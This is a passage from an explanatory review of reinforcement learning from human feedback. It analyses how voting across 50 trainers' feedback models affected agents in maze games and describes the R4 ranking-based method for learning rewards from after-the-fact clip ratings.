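Pooling feedback helps the agents that weak trainers started because it replaces most of those trainers' influence. After the first minutes, a trainer's own feedback is one of 50 sources the agent learns from. The trainer's other influence is on the agent's state at the end of the live session, and in the maze games, nearly an hour of further training can make up for a poor start.

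This also explains most of a result that Ji and Chen find puzzling. With voting, the top 15 trainers' agents did about as well as those of all 50, although the top 15 were ahead with every other method that used people's feedback. The voting method takes votes from all 50 models. If it did so for both groups, their agents learned from the same combined judgement, so we would expect little difference between them.

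Ji and Chen's explanation is that voting can filter out noise from less consistent trainers. They counted how many votes for the winning side came from trainers in each test-score group.

| Group | Share of trainers | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.0% |

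These figures are evidence against the idea that the bottom 15 gave poor feedback. If these trainers' models had voted at random while everyone else's voted for the winner 70% of the time, the bottom 15's models would have cast about 23% of the winning votes. In fact, they cast nearly their full share in every game, including Find Treasure, where test scores had best predicted success.

People with low test scores may judge an agent about as well as anyone else, and their agents may have done worse for some other reason, such as badly timed ratings in the live session. Or most of the votes may have been easy. In the examples the paper shows, the models rank an agent that explores above one that stalls near the start, and one that approaches a treasure above one that walks away from it, which almost anyone's feedback would teach them to do. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers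 could count only the pairs on which the models' votes were closely divided.

Pooling also takes more human time. Fifty people each gave ten minutes of feedback on a maze game, which adds up to more than eight hours per game. The paper doesn't test how many voters are enough. It also doesn't weight the votes by each trainer's reliability, although the simulated Pac-Man experiments did so with an estimated C, so a careless trainer's model counts as much as a careful one's.

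### Ratings given after the fact

People also differ from one another when they have time to think. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had participants watch recorded behavior in two robotic tasks and sort each clip into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Unlike trainers giving live reward, these participants judged a whole clip after it had ended.

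The learning program, R4, draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the total reward it predicts for them, and adjusts its predictions until the ranking matches the person's. If clips rated 0, 1 and 2 get predicted ranks of 1, 0 and 2, the error is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. R4 uses only the order of the classes, whereas an older rating method also requires the researcher to set in advance how much reward each class stands for.

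Kharyal and colleagues also allow for changing standards. When R4 collects ratings while an agent is still learning, it can begin with several classes for poor behavior, so that raters can distinguish bad attempts from slightly less bad ones. Once better attempts appear, it merges those classes into one and adds new ones at the top.

In the user study, R4 outperformed the older method "despite substantial inter-participant variability", and participants reported a low mental workload. Kharyal and colleagues published the ratings for other researchers to use.
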